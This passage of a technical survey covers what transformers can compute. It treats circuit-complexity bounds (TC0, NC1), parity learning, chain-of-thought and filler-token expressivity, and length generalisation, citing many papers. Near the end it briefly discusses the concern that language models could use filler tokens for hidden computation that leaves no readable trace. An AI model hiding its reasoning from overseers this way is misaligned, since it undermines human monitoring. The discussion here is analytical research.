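All positions and heads run in parallel. Another lookup table of depth 3 produces the initial vectors, so L layers need a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2D)L. For 12 layers this is 111 + 24D, whatever the length of the prompt, while the number of gates grows polynomially with that length.

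The majority gates are needed only for the sums. If every head attends to a single position, no sum is needed, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that such encoders stay within the smaller class AC0. A head that averages can compute the majority function. If the value is 1 at every token "1" and 0 at every token "0", the average exceeds one half exactly when most tokens are 1. AC0 circuits can't do this at every length, so a proof for ordinary attention needs majority gates.

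Merrill and Sabharwal also proved that a machine with logarithmic memory can generate these circuits, which makes them uniform. In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022), they strengthened this result by showing that a procedure can answer questions about the circuit in logarithmic time. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), constant-depth transformers can recognise everything in uniform TC0 if they receive enough filler tokens, so the bound can't be lowered in general.

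### How many bits each number may have

*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) shows that transformers stay within TC0 even when the number of bits per number grows as any fixed power of n, so the limit does not come from the small number of bits. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, n² would mean a million bits per number.

He also removed rounding entirely for transformers that have rational weights, use no layer normalisation (a step that rescales each vector), and attend equally to all positions with the highest score. Such a model can store each value as a fraction. Averaging n fractions requires a common denominator, which makes the numbers up to about n times longer, so after L layers they can be up to about nᴸ times longer. Because L is fixed, this length is still polynomial in n, so TC0 circuits can add, multiply and divide the integers.

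Softmax contains exponentials, so fractions can't represent it exactly. Chiang showed instead that a TC0 circuit can approximate the model's output with an error of 2 to the power −nᵏ, for any fixed k. An exact softmax transformer could therefore exceed TC0 only if its outputs for accepted and rejected inputs differed by even less than that. Chiang acknowledges that this precision is far beyond anything practical, but the result makes rounding an unlikely explanation for the limit.

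With a fixed number of bits of precision, transformers are much weaker and fall into AC0. *Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (2023) implies that no such encoder can recognise, at every length, a row of zeros followed by the same number of ones. Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues (2026), in *Encoder–Decoder Transformers*, studied models that use fixed-size floating-point numbers and receive no information about position. These can check whether a text contains exactly five a's but not whether it contains more a's than b's. Once a floating-point sum is large enough, adding another small number leaves it unchanged, so counting stops at some maximum. Real models use a fixed number of bits, so if anything, letting the precision grow with log n overestimates what they can compute.

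### No fixed depth is enough, unless TC0 equals NC1

If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could track five objects through a shuffle of any length, the tracking problem would be in TC0. By Barrington's theorem, everything else in NC1 would be too, so the two classes would be equal. Chiang points out that the same reasoning nearly settles which finite automata a transformer can simulate. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule that sets the next state from the current state and the next symbol. The set of strings it accepts is either complete for NC1 or recognisable by constant-depth circuits that can count modulo a fixed number. Given suitable positional encodings, transformers whose heads average over the top-scoring positions can recognise every set of the second kind, but they can recognise sets of the first kind only if TC0 equals NC1.

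Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that this limit results from the same parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train, and that any equally parallel architecture will probably have similar limits. State-space models support this view. They update a running memory with a simple linear formula, and their designers hoped this would make them better than transformers at tracking changes. Merrill and colleagues proved that the common versions, including Mamba, are also within TC0. With a small change that lets each input determine how the whole memory is transformed, one layer can track permutations.

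Like nearly all such results, this one is conditional and asymptotic. It gives no length at which a 12-layer model must start to fail, whereas the argument about one-layer models in the previous section gave a specific number of names beyond which errors are certain.

The result is also about the worst case, so a transformer might fail only on rare lists. With arbitrary permutations, though, the failures are unlikely to be confined to rare lists, because any list can be disguised as a random one. The disguise inserts a random permutation after each item and that permutation's inverse before the next, so the insertions all cancel except the last, which is easy to undo. A circuit that gave the right answer for clearly more than half of all random lists could therefore handle any list by disguising it many times and taking a majority vote, still with constant depth. (The disguises require random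 numbers, so this argument needs the slightly stronger conjecture that even non-uniform TC0 circuits can't solve everything in NC1.) Stories and chess games are not random lists, however, so a model may do well on them without handling every shuffle.

Asking the model many times doesn't remove the limit either. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) showed that a majority vote over polynomially many chains of thought of constant length is still in TC0.

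### Shortcuts for simpler automata

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), Liu, Ash and colleagues asked how few layers a transformer needs to imitate an automaton on an input of n symbols. A transformer with n layers could carry out one update per layer, and they call any solution with far fewer layers a shortcut.

Every automaton has a shortcut with about log n layers, including the one that tracks five cups. Each input symbol acts as a table that maps each old state to a new one, and the layers combine these tables in pairs, using the doubling described in the previous section. The embedding dimension needs to grow only in proportion to the number of states.

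For solvable automata, a constant number of layers is enough. Liu and colleagues use a theorem, proved by Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes in 1965, that any automaton can be split into simpler ones that feed into each other, much like the two machines that tracked three objects above. If the automaton is solvable, theParts can all be either counters that return to zero after reaching some number or memory cells that hold the last value written to them. One layer can run either kind, by spreading attention over many positions to count or concentrating it on one position to find the most recent write.

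The number of layers then depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. However, the width of the feed-forward network in this construction grows doubly exponentially with the number of states. Some automata have shortcuts that need a much smaller network. Two layers are enough to track a walker who moves left and right along a corridor with a wall at each end, however long the corridor is. The model can find the last time the walker was at a wall and add up the moves since then.

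Liu and colleagues also trained shallow transformers on many automata and found that ordinary training discovers shortcuts. But these transformers did poorly on inputs longer than those in the training data, and did worse than recurrent networks when the training data revealed fewer of the correct states. Transformers trained to write down each state as they went, with their attention biased towards recent tokens, could learn the step-by-step method instead.

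### Letting depth grow with log n

The logarithmic shortcut of Liu and colleagues needs different weights for each input length and leaves out residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, solved both problems with a looped transformer. For an input of length n, it repeats a block of 8 layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times and finishes with 9 more layers, using the same weights for any length. Part of the block divides position numbers to work out which positions take part in the current round. A model without loops can have this information built into each layer, so 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough.

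According to the formula, weights exist that let a 32-layer model track five objects through 64 permutations, and an 80-layer model through 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, which seems to ignore the rounding in the formula.) So the theorem about constant depth may have little effect on an 80-layer model, if training finds such weights.

Logarithmic depth is also enough to decide whether a directed graph contains a route from one node to another, a problem that is probably outside NC1. A looped transformer can do this with 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers, where n is the number of nodes. In each round it doubles the length of the routes it can detect, by checking for every pair of nodes whether some third node links two shorter routes. A graph with 128 nodes takes 32 layers, but it also needs about 2.1 million filler tokens, one for each combination of three nodes. In practice,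 the number of tokens would limit the size of the graph long before the number of layers did.

A transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with n, or if it writes a number of intermediate tokens proportional to log n. Longer chains of thought let it compute more. Logarithmic depth isn't enough for the hardest problems in P, such as computing the output of an arbitrary circuit of logic gates, unless highly parallel computation can solve every problem in P.

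### Depth and length in trained models

Merrill and colleagues compared architectures on lists of permutations from A₅. Transformers and common state-space models with a fixed number of layers didn't learn the task, while a one-layer recurrent network did. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it, because the transformers also had more trouble than the recurrent network on easier groups, where no theorem rules out a solution. At least some of the failures may therefore come from training.

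The experiments in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* are more informative because they vary the depth. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on 100 million lists of up to 1,024 permutations from A₅. At every position, the model had to output the combined result of the permutations so far. They measured how far along the list each model stayed at least 95 per cent accurate, and kept the best of several training runs for each size.

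In one series the embedding dimension was 512 and the number of layers d ranged from 6 to 24. The length n that the models could handle followed the line

d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8

which accounts for 93 per cent of the variation. Doubling the length took about five more layers. According to this line, 6 layers could handle about 23 permutations and 24 layers about 310. In the other series the depth was 6 and the embedding dimension w ranged from 128 to 1,024. These results followed

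n = 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7

which accounts for 98 per cent of the variation. Doubling the embedding dimension added only about seven permutations. To reach 100 permutations, a model with dimension 512 would need about 16 layers, while a model with 6 layers would need a dimension of more than 800,000. That last figure is far outside the range of the experiment, which covered only four dimensions, but the contrast between depth and width is clear.

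The next table compares the number of layers in the two constructions with the line fitted to the trained models. The value of 32 is an extrapolation, since no model had more than 24 layers.

| Permutations | Looped construction | Construction without loops | Trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 57 | 29 | 13 |
| 256 | 73 | 37 | 23 |
| 1,024 | 89 | 45 | 32 |

Merrill and Sabharwal emphasise that the trained models' slope of 4.8 layers per doubling lies between the 4 and 8 of their constructions, but the trained models needed far fewer layers in total. With 24 layers, the construction without loops guarantees success only up to 16 permutations, while the trained models managed about 310. The trained models may combine several permutations at once in the early layers, where the constructions combine only two, or they may use a different method. Measuring accuracy can't distinguish between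 these explanations.

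## Parity: a function that can be expressed but is hard to learn

With two cups instead of five, tracking a shuffle only requires knowing whether the number of swaps was odd or even. If a 1 stands for a swap and a 0 for no swap, this is the parity problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. It is much easier than tracking five cups. It only requires counting, so it is in TC0 and the limit from the previous section doesn't apply. A recurrent network needs to store only one bit and learns the task easily, but transformers that answer without intermediate steps do not learn it easily. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) cites a series of studies in which researchers had difficulty training transformers on parity, and in which solutions for short strings failed on longer ones.

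### How much one bit can matter

Flipping any bit of a string changes its parity, so a model must use every bit to compute it. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that a transformer with hard attention, where each head attends to only one position, can't use every bit when the string is long.

His proof fixes some of the bits to control where the model attends. For each head, Hahn ranks the positions by the highest attention score they could get. If the bits that give a top position its highest score are fixed, the head never attends to anything ranked below it. He uses a probabilistic argument to show that fixing a small share of the string, say a tenth, is enough to do this for every head in a layer. He then repeats the argument layer by layer, until the output depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c doesn't grow with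 the length of the string. A long enough string therefore has a free bit that doesn't affect the output. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model gets one of the two strings wrong. The model can still check whether a string contains only ones, because a single 0 settles the answer and one head can find it.

The number c grows very fast with depth. Removing a layer turns c into c(2ᶜkH + 1), where H is the number of heads and k is a constant that must be large for the proof to work. Even if k and H were both 1, removing three layers would raise c from 1 to 3, then to 27, then to about 3.6 billion. The proof therefore guarantees a mistake only on enormously long strings. Hahn notes that for any maximum string length, someone could build a transformer that makes no mistakes.

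Softmax attention gives every position some weight, so when the scores are bounded, each position's share shrinks as the input grows. If all scores lie between −A and A, no position out of n can receive a weight above e²ᴬ/(n − 1). With scores between −1 and 1 and 1,001 tokens, that is 0.74 per cent. Hahn showed that this dilution persists through all the layers. Changing any one symbol except the last changes the final vector by at most a constant divided by n, where the constant depends on the weights and the number of layers. Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parity, but the model's outputs for them move closer together as the strings get longer. The probability it gives to the right answer therefore ends up no better than chance.

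### Right answers with almost no confidence

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, nevertheless built a transformer that computes parity for strings of any length. It has two layers, two heads per layer and nine dimensions. It computes the answer at an extra token at the start of the string, in position 0. Let n be the number of tokens including this one, and k the number of ones.

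In the first layer, one head spreads its attention evenly, which gives every position the average k/n. The feed-forward network compares this with i/n, which the positional encoding supplies, and marks the position where i = k. The second layer checks whether the marked position is odd or even. One of its heads favours odd positions, the other favours even ones, and the model subtracts the second result from the first. When n is even, the result is

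s = ± 2 tanh(c) / n²

with a plus sign if k is odd and a minus sign if k is even. Here c is a positive constant that sets how strongly the heads prefer their positions. The model converts s into a probability and answers "odd" if it is above one half.

With c = 1, the probability is 51.1 per cent for the string 10110 and 50.00004 per cent for a string of 999 bits with an odd number of ones. The model is right both times. Hahn proved a limit on how far one bit can move the output, but accuracy depends only on which side of one half the output falls. His theorem about hard attention doesn't apply either, because the first layer averages over the whole string. Chiang and Cholak ran their model on random strings of up to 1,000 bits, and it made no mistakes.

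Layer normalisation can make the model's predictions more confident. It subtracts the mean from each vector and divides the result by its standard deviation, so a tiny vector comes out as large as a big one. Chiang and Cholak added a layer in which s and −s are the only nonzero entries, and after normalisation their size no longer depends on n. Hahn's limit doesn't apply to this construction, because his proof assumes that a small change in a vector can't cause an arbitrarily large change in the output. Real implementations add a small constant to the variance to avoid division by zero, but this brings Hahn's limit back. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that how theorists model layer normalisation can drastically change what a transformer can express.

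### Why training misses the solution

Chiang and Cholak also tried to train a transformer with the same number of layers and heads. Neither it nor the many variants they tried learned parity. To show why their solution is hard to find, they varied the one weight that computes k/n, whose correct value is 1. On either side of that value, the error rises and falls so rapidly that gradient descent would have trouble recovering from even a small deviation. For example, if the weight is 1.002, a string with 500 ones looks like a string with 501, and the model gives the wrong answer. At 1.004, it looks like a string with 502, and the answer is right again.

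Hahn's limit can't fully explain why parity is hard to learn, because it applies equally to reporting the first bit of a string, which transformers learn much more easily. But models trained on that task with strings of length 10 did hardly better than chance at length 1,000, because the other positions diluted the attention on the first bit. Multiplying the attention scores by log n solved this problem completely.

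Hahn and Rofin identified a property that separates the two tasks. The average sensitivity of a function is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of length n. For 100 bits, it is 1 for reporting the first bit, about 8 for majority and 100 for parity. They proved that if a transformer computes a very sensitive function, its output is also very sensitive to its weights. Suppose its outputs are +1 and −1, and someone shifts the weights by a tiny amount in a random direction. On long enough strings, the average squared change in the output is at least about

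average sensitivity / n

minus a term that shrinks exponentially as the embedding dimension grows. For parity the ratio is 1. A model that always output 0 would also have a squared error of 1, so even a tiny random shift does at least about as much damage as replacing the model with one that gives no information. For majority the ratio tends to zero. The theorem requires an embedding dimension more than 12 times the number of layers, which ordinary language models satisfy. Chiang and Cholak's hand-built model is too small for it, but it turned out to be just as fragile.

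Weights that compute parity therefore lie in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights greatly increase the error. Gradient descent starts from random weights, which tend to compute functions of low sensitivity, and its steps can easily miss such a minimum. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on longer strings, the minima for parity became sharper, while those for majority did not change significantly. The theorem proves only that the minimum is sharp. It doesn't prove that training will miss it, though that inference is consistent with the training failures and with parity getting harder to learn as strings get longer.

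Layer normalisation doesn't avoid the problem. Hahn and Rofin showed that, with the other weights fixed, the square of the factor by which layer normalisation enlarges vectors must on average grow almost as fast as √n, and large factors produce very sharp minima. The same difficulty should affect other tasks. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) lists multiplication, finding a median and deciding whether one node of a graph is reachable from another as tasks whose sensitivity also grows in proportion to n.

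### Writing down the running parity

With a chain of thought, the model can go through the string and write down the parity so far after each bit. With E for even and O for odd, the string 0010100 gives

E E O O E E E

Each letter depends only on the previous letter and the next bit, so every step has a sensitivity of 2, however long the string is. According to Hahn and Rofin, the sharpness then disappears. The chain has one letter per bit, and the next section covers how short it could be.

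Each step is trivial once the model has found the next bit, but finding it can be difficult. The distance between a letter and its bit depends on the length of the string, so on longer strings the model has to look back further than it did in training. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer models with 25 million parameters to write this chain for strings of up to 30 bits. The models failed when tested on longer strings of up to 60 bits.

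Models of the same size succeeded on strings of twice the training length with a different chain. It starts with E and adds a letter only for each 1, so that 0010100 gives

E O E

The model alternates between E and O until it has written one more letter than there are ones in the string, so it only has to count and never has to find a particular bit. For each format, Kraus and colleagues report the three best of several training runs, chosen with the help of validation strings longer than those in training. The comparison between the two chains is fair, but a typical run may do worse.

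Kraus and colleagues also cite a proof by Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki that transformers can solve parity efficiently with a chain of thought.

### Which chains work on longer inputs

Kraus and colleagues explain these results with C-RASP, a small programming language for describing what transformers do. Its programs can count the earlier tokens of a given kind and add, subtract and compare those counts. In the version used here, they can also look back a fixed number of places. Kraus and colleagues combine C-RASP with an idealised model of training from Xinting Huang and colleagues, in which the learner receives every input up to some length and picks the simplest transformer that fits them all. If a C-RASP program for the task exists, this learner will eventually find a solution that also works on longer inputs.

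Their main theorem concerns chains of thought that a C-RASP program can write. If such a chain answers a yes-or-no question correctly for every input, the problem is in TC0, however long the chain is. In the proof, Alice has the input and Bob writes the chain. The program uses the input only through counts, so Alice can send Bob a fixed number of counts of about log n bits each, and from these he can write the entire chain. With three counts and an input of 1,000 tokens, there are about a billion possible messages. This number grows only polynomially with n, so a circuit can compute the counts with majority gates and then look up Bob's final answer in a table. (The table can hold the results of arbitrarily long chains, so these circuits need not be uniform.)

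One count is enough to compute parity, but tracking five cups depends on the order of the swaps, which a few counts don't preserve. With chain of thought, a transformer can express solutions to problems outside TC0. But if Kraus and colleagues are right, training it on short examples won't reliably produce a solution that works at every length.

For a problem outside TC0, the theorem shows only that some rule for choosing the test length from the training length leads to failure infinitely often. That rule could make the test inputs vastly longer than the training inputs, so the theorem doesn't exclude a model that always succeeds at twice the training length.

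It also assumes a fixed alphabet. Kraus and colleagues proved that if the vocabulary can instead grow with the input, a chain of thought can simulate any computer program and still work on longer inputs under a similar model of training. The chain's length is proportional to the program's running time plus the length of the input. Each position gets its own label, or signpost, and the model finds a position by matching labels. The chain records changes of value, such as "from 0 to 1", and the model works out the current value by counting the changes. When they trained models to track five objects through up to 30 swaps, signposts let the models handle lists 1.7 times as long, and also recording changes increased this further. With training lists of up to 50 swaps, however, only one run generalised.

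Real models have a fixed vocabulary, but also a maximum input length. Kraus and colleagues note that it would be enough to have half as many signposts as tokens in the context, or 128,000 for a context of 256,000 tokens. They also tried ordinary numbers as signposts in prompts for three older open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. This generally improved results on Boolean formulas and on tracking five objects, especially for longer inputs.

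The proof also assumes a standard positional encoding. It covers transformers with no positional encoding and those with a separate vector for each position, and Kraus and colleagues expect the same failure with the relative encodings that many language models use. Hongjian Jiang and colleagues avoided the limit with a specially designed encoding, but nobody has yet trained a language model with it.

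The model of training is harder to judge. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) calls C-RASP the most predictive account of length generalisation its authors know. But a prediction that a model will eventually generalise may be of little use. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, in general, no algorithm can compute how long the training inputs must be. For transformers with fixed precision, there is a computable bound on this length, but it grows exponentially. The idealised learner also doesn't use gradient descent. Kraus and colleagues cite one proof that gradient descent can learn to track permutations using a chain of thought that works on longer inputs, but it also needs a growing alphabet.

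In *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization*, Wei (2026) nevertheless uses the theorem to argue that transformers can't learn to apply a finite set of rules to sentences nested to any depth. Evaluating sentences built from "both … and", "either … or" and "it is not the case that" is as hard as evaluating Boolean formulas, which is probably outside TC0. The argument depends on the fixed alphabet, and Kraus and colleagues found that models trained on Boolean formulas generalised much better with signposts. Wei also tries to explain why transformers score poorly on a language benchmark, but the benchmark's sentences have at most 12 levels of nesting, and a theorem about unlimited depth doesn't predict failure at that depth.

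## Evaluating a circuit: what written steps add and what blank ones add

The chain of thought for parity has one letter per bit. The same approach works for any circuit of logic gates if the model writes one token per gate. In the circuit value problem, the prompt describes a circuit and its inputs, and the task is to find the output. Every problem in P reduces to it, so if a transformer of constant depth could solve it without writing intermediate steps, all of P would be in TC0, which most complexity theorists believe is false.

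The small circuit below checks whether exactly one of its two inputs is 1, which is the parity of two bits.

| Gate | Type | Reads from | Value for inputs 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Input | – | 1 |
| 2 | Input | – | 0 |
| 3 | NOT | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | NOT | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | AND | 1 and 4 | 1 |
| 6 | AND | 2 and 3 | 0 |
| 7 | OR | 5 and 6 | 1 |

Each gate reads only from gates above it, so a person could fill in the last column from top to bottom.

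### One gate per written token

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) constructs a transformer that does the same. It reads the inputs 1 0 and writes 0 1 1 0 1, the values of gates 3 to 7. The positional encoding stores the wiring. At position 4, for example, it records that the next gate computes the AND of gates 1 and 4. Attention fetches the values at those two positions, the feed-forward network combines them, and the model writes 1 as the value of gate 5.

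Each pass evaluates one gate, so the number of layers doesn't depend on the depth of the circuit. The number of tokens is proportional to the number of gates, T. The construction uses softmax attention and a fixed number of bits per value, with rounding after every operation. The embedding dimension must grow in proportion to log n so that every position can have a different encoding.

The positional encoding contains the circuit's wiring, so each input length needs its own model. With polynomially many tokens, such a non-uniform family of models can solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-size circuits. In the circuit value problem, the prompt contains the circuit to be evaluated, and the positional encoding contains the wiring of a larger circuit that evaluates other circuits.

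### Training with and without the chain

Li and colleagues also trained transformers on randomly generated circuits. The prompt used four tokens to describe each gate, giving its type, two inputs and number. The chain of thought also used four tokens per gate, giving its type, the values of its two inputs and its own value. All the models had an embedding dimension of 512 and 8 heads, but the number of layers varied. Training lasted a million steps, with 64 new examples per step.

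A chain of thought might help only because it gives the model more to learn from. To test this, the researchers trained a third group of models with hints. These models had to predict the intermediate values at positions in the prompt, but they never read those values back. This gave them similar information during training but no extra sequential steps.

Hints helped, but the chain of thought helped more, and its advantage was largest in models with few layers. The same was true of combining permutations of five objects and of repeatedly squaring a number modulo a prime, two other tasks that probably can't be done quickly in parallel. On the permutation task, models without a chain of thought usually had an accuracy of about 20 per cent, no better than guessing one of five numbers.

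A chain of thought also helped with addition modulo 7, which is in TC0. Shallow models with hints learned the task at moderate lengths, but a chain worked much better on long inputs. As with parity, a chain can therefore make a task easier to learn even when a transformer could compute the answer without one. The experiments don't test whether the models learned a general method, because each model was trained and tested on inputs of a single length.

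### How much a chain of a given length adds

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine by writing t tokens before answering. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Conversely, a Turing machine can simulate a transformer that reads n input tokens and writes t more in about n² + t² steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, because each of the n + t positions attends to all the earlier ones. If t is polynomial in n, both simulations take polynomial time, so transformers that write polynomially many tokens solve exactly the problems in P.

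In the simulation, each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step. No token contains the whole tape, so the transformer has to work out which symbol is at the machine's current position. It adds up the recorded moves to get the position, finds the most recent step at which the machine was there, and reads the symbol written at that step.

The difficulty is that attention computes averages, not sums. If the machine is at place 3 after 10 tokens, attention returns 3/10, but after 20 tokens it returns 3/20. Merrill and Sabharwal make the two comparable with layer normalisation. At token i, the model forms the vector

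(x/i, 1/i, −x/i, −1/i)

where x is the place, and scales it to length 1. The i then cancels, so place 3 gives the same vector at every token. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the places are equal and less than 1 if they differ.

Unlike Li and colleagues' construction, this version uses the same weights for every input length, but it needs other assumptions. The number of bits grows in proportion to log n, and each head averages over the positions with the highest score. The model must also be able to normalise part of a vector separately, and its mask must stop a position from attending to itself.

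Shorter chains add less. With a number of tokens proportional to n, the model can run any finite automaton, including the one that tracks five cups, by writing down the state after each symbol. With a number proportional to n², it can decide whether a directed graph contains a route between two nodes.

Chains of about log n tokens add little. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a model with such a chain stays within L, because a machine with logarithmic memory can store the whole chain and recompute each pass as needed. They knew of no specific problem for which so short a chain would help. Li and colleagues proved a tighter bound, TC0, for models that use fixed-point numbers with about log n bits. With 1,000 input tokens and a vocabulary of two symbols, a chain of ten tokens has only 1,024 possible versions. A circuit can try them all in parallel, check which one the model would write, and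 return its answer. A chain of 1,000 tokens would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions, too many for this method.

The next table gives the assumptions behind each result.

| Written tokens | What the model can compute | Bits per value | Attention | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About log n | Only problems in AC0 | Fixed | Softmax | Li and colleagues |
| About log n | Only problems in TC0 | About log n, fixed-point | Softmax | Li and colleagues |
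| About n | Every finite automaton | About log n | Average over top scores | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| About T | Every circuit with T gates | Fixed | Softmax | Li and colleagues |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P | About log n | Average over top scores | Merrill and Sabharwal |

### From hard attention to softmax

The exact match with P depends on attention that can select the highest score, however small the margin. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, a correct match has a dot product of 1. The dot product for places 3 and 4 is 0.997, and for places 100 and 101 it is only about 5 billionths below 1. Softmax would give those last two positions almost the same weight unless the model multiplied its scores by hundreds of millions, and that factor would have to grow with the length of the chain.

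*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proved that softmax attention can nevertheless simulate any Turing machine, however long the machine runs. The proof uses chains of thought that a program in C-RASP, the counting language from the previous section, can write. If the input is a single repeated letter, the proof needs no positional information. This fits the theorem of Kraus and colleagues that such chains can't go beyond TC0 without uniformity, because the only information in a row of identical letters is its length, which a single count captures. For arbitrary inputs, the proof needs a relative positional encoding, which depends on the distance between two tokens.

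The result answers a theoretical question, but the simulation is slow. Brösamle and Eckstein point out in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) that the number of written tokens grows exponentially with the Turing machine's running time, and the number of bits grows in proportion to that running time.

Brösamle and Eckstein avoid both drawbacks by letting the model grow. Their softmax transformer writes a number of tokens proportional to the running time plus the input length, while its depth and embedding dimension grow with the logarithm of an upper bound on the running time. The correct position's score is higher than the others by a clear margin, so rounding has little effect. They calculate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, is precise enough for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. In earlier constructions that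 need log n bits of precision, rounding can cause errors even in short contexts with 32-bit numbers.

To test which account better predicts what models learn, they also trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out a depth-first search. The models failed beyond a certain context length. Larger models handled longer contexts, as the new construction suggests, while moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. Small models solved very hard Sudokus when they could periodically replace their notes with a summary, which kept the context short. These results come from only one task.

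### How short a chain can be

A model that writes out every gate may write more than it needs to. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* gives minimum lengths for chains of thought in transformers where each head attends to a single position. For the parity of n bits, the chain's length must grow at least linearly with n, so the chain with one letter per bit is as short as possible up to a constant factor.

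The proof extends Hahn's method of fixing some of the input bits. After the first round of fixing, each vector depends on only a bounded number of the remaining bits. Fixing that many bits for each head and layer then determines the first written token, and the same procedure determines the next. If the chain is much shorter than the input, this determines every token, including the answer, while most of the input bits are still free. Parity depends on every bit, so a chain that short cannot compute it.

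The same argument applies to several other tasks. In the table, N is the number of binary digits in each factor or the number of values in the list.

| Task | Minimum length grows at least as | Shortest known chain grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | n |
| Multiplying two numbers | N | N log N |
| Finding the median | N | N |
| Finding a route in a directed graph | Edges × log(nodes) | Edges × log(nodes) |

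For multiplication, the lower bound holds even for computing a single digit in the middle of the product. The method taught in school takes about N² steps to multiply two N-digit numbers. The shorter chain uses the Fourier transform and needs on the order of 10,000 tokens for 1,000-digit numbers, instead of a million.

These bounds don't depend on an unproved conjecture, and they hold even if each input length has its own model. But they don't apply to softmax attention, since Chiang and Cholak's two-layer transformer computes parity without a chain. That solution is very hard to learn, so the open question is whether softmax transformers can learn to solve such tasks with short chains.

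Experiments suggest that the chain can shrink only by a constant factor. Models trained on parity for strings of up to 500 bits still succeeded when the chain contained only every third letter, but struggled with fewer. On directed graphs with 5 to 35 nodes, models that wrote out a search were always right, while models without a chain did no better than chance except on very small graphs. Two older reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also wrote chains for parity and multiplication that grew at least in proportion to the input.

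### Replacing the steps with dots

Suppose the model in the first example wrote five dots instead of the values 0 1 1 0 1. Like all filler tokens, the dots add positions that the model can process in parallel, but no sequential steps.

The five positions could still be useful if the positional encoding stores the wiring as before, because each position can then compute one gate. The first layer computes gates 3 and 4, the second computes gates 5 and 6, and the third computes gate 7. This method needs as many layers as the circuit is deep when the positions hold dots, but a fixed number of layers is enough for any depth when the model writes out the values, because each written value becomes input to the first layer.

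Dots help most when a problem has many small, independent parts. One layer of attention compares about n² pairs of positions, which isn't enough to check every combination of three items separately. Adding n³ dots provides one position for each combination. The looped transformer that searched a directed graph used its filler tokens this way.

A constant-depth transformer stays within TC0 even with polynomially many dots, because the circuit that simulates it gets wider but keeps the same depth and a polynomial size. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that padded models compute exactly TC0 if they have about log n bits of precision and heads that average over the top-scoring positions. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) report that Charles London and Varun Kanade found a matching result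 for softmax attention. With an embedding dimension of about log n and enough pause tokens, another kind of filler, their models compute exactly AC0 if the number of bits is fixed and exactly TC0 if it grows as log n.

Dots help much less with parity than a written chain does. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* proves that if each head attends to a single position, the number of dots needed to compute parity grows faster than any polynomial in n. An exponential number is enough. In the experiments, models with dots still didn't learn parity on longer strings, even with many more dots than input bits.

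Results from language models are mixed. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Jason Wei and colleagues, who prompted a model to write only dots, as many as there would have been tokens in the solution. The model did no better than when it answered directly. Svete and colleagues cite work by Jacob Pfau and colleagues and by Sachin Goyal and colleagues in which filler or pause tokens improved performance on various tasks. These findings are compatible, because dots can help only if the task has parts that the model can compute in parallel and the model has learned to use the extra positions, which it learns from training and not from a prompt to write dots.

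Pfau and colleagues also raised the concern that language models could carry out computations that leave no readable trace. The parity result suggests a limit to such hidden computation, since a task whose answer is highly sensitive to its input may still require meaningful tokens. However, the proof covers only hard attention, and real models use softmax.

### Which assumptions matter

Results about transformers often change when the assumptions change slightly, so it is hard to know which results apply to real models. Svete and colleagues found that most of these assumptions stop mattering when the model has polynomially many filler tokens. The embedding dimension times the number of bits per value must still be at least about log n, so that the model can tell positions apart. Beyond that, what the model can compute depends only on how many layers it runs and whether the number of bits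 per value is fixed or grows with the input.

| Layers | Fixed number of bits | About log n bits or more |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | AC0 | TC0 |
| A block repeated about log n times | AC1 | TC1 |
| A block repeated about (log n)² times | AC2 | TC2 |

AC1 and TC1 allow the same gates as AC0 and TC0, but their circuits can have depth proportional to log n. For AC2 and TC2, the depth can be proportional to (log n)². Softmax attention and averaging over the top scores give the same classes. Neither increasing the embedding dimension further nor using more than about log n bits changes these classes.

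The softmax models imitate hard attention by making their attention sharper as the input grows, so each input length needs a slightly different model. A simple procedure generates all of these models, which keeps the families uniform. Svete and colleagues leave open whether a single softmax model could do this at every length.

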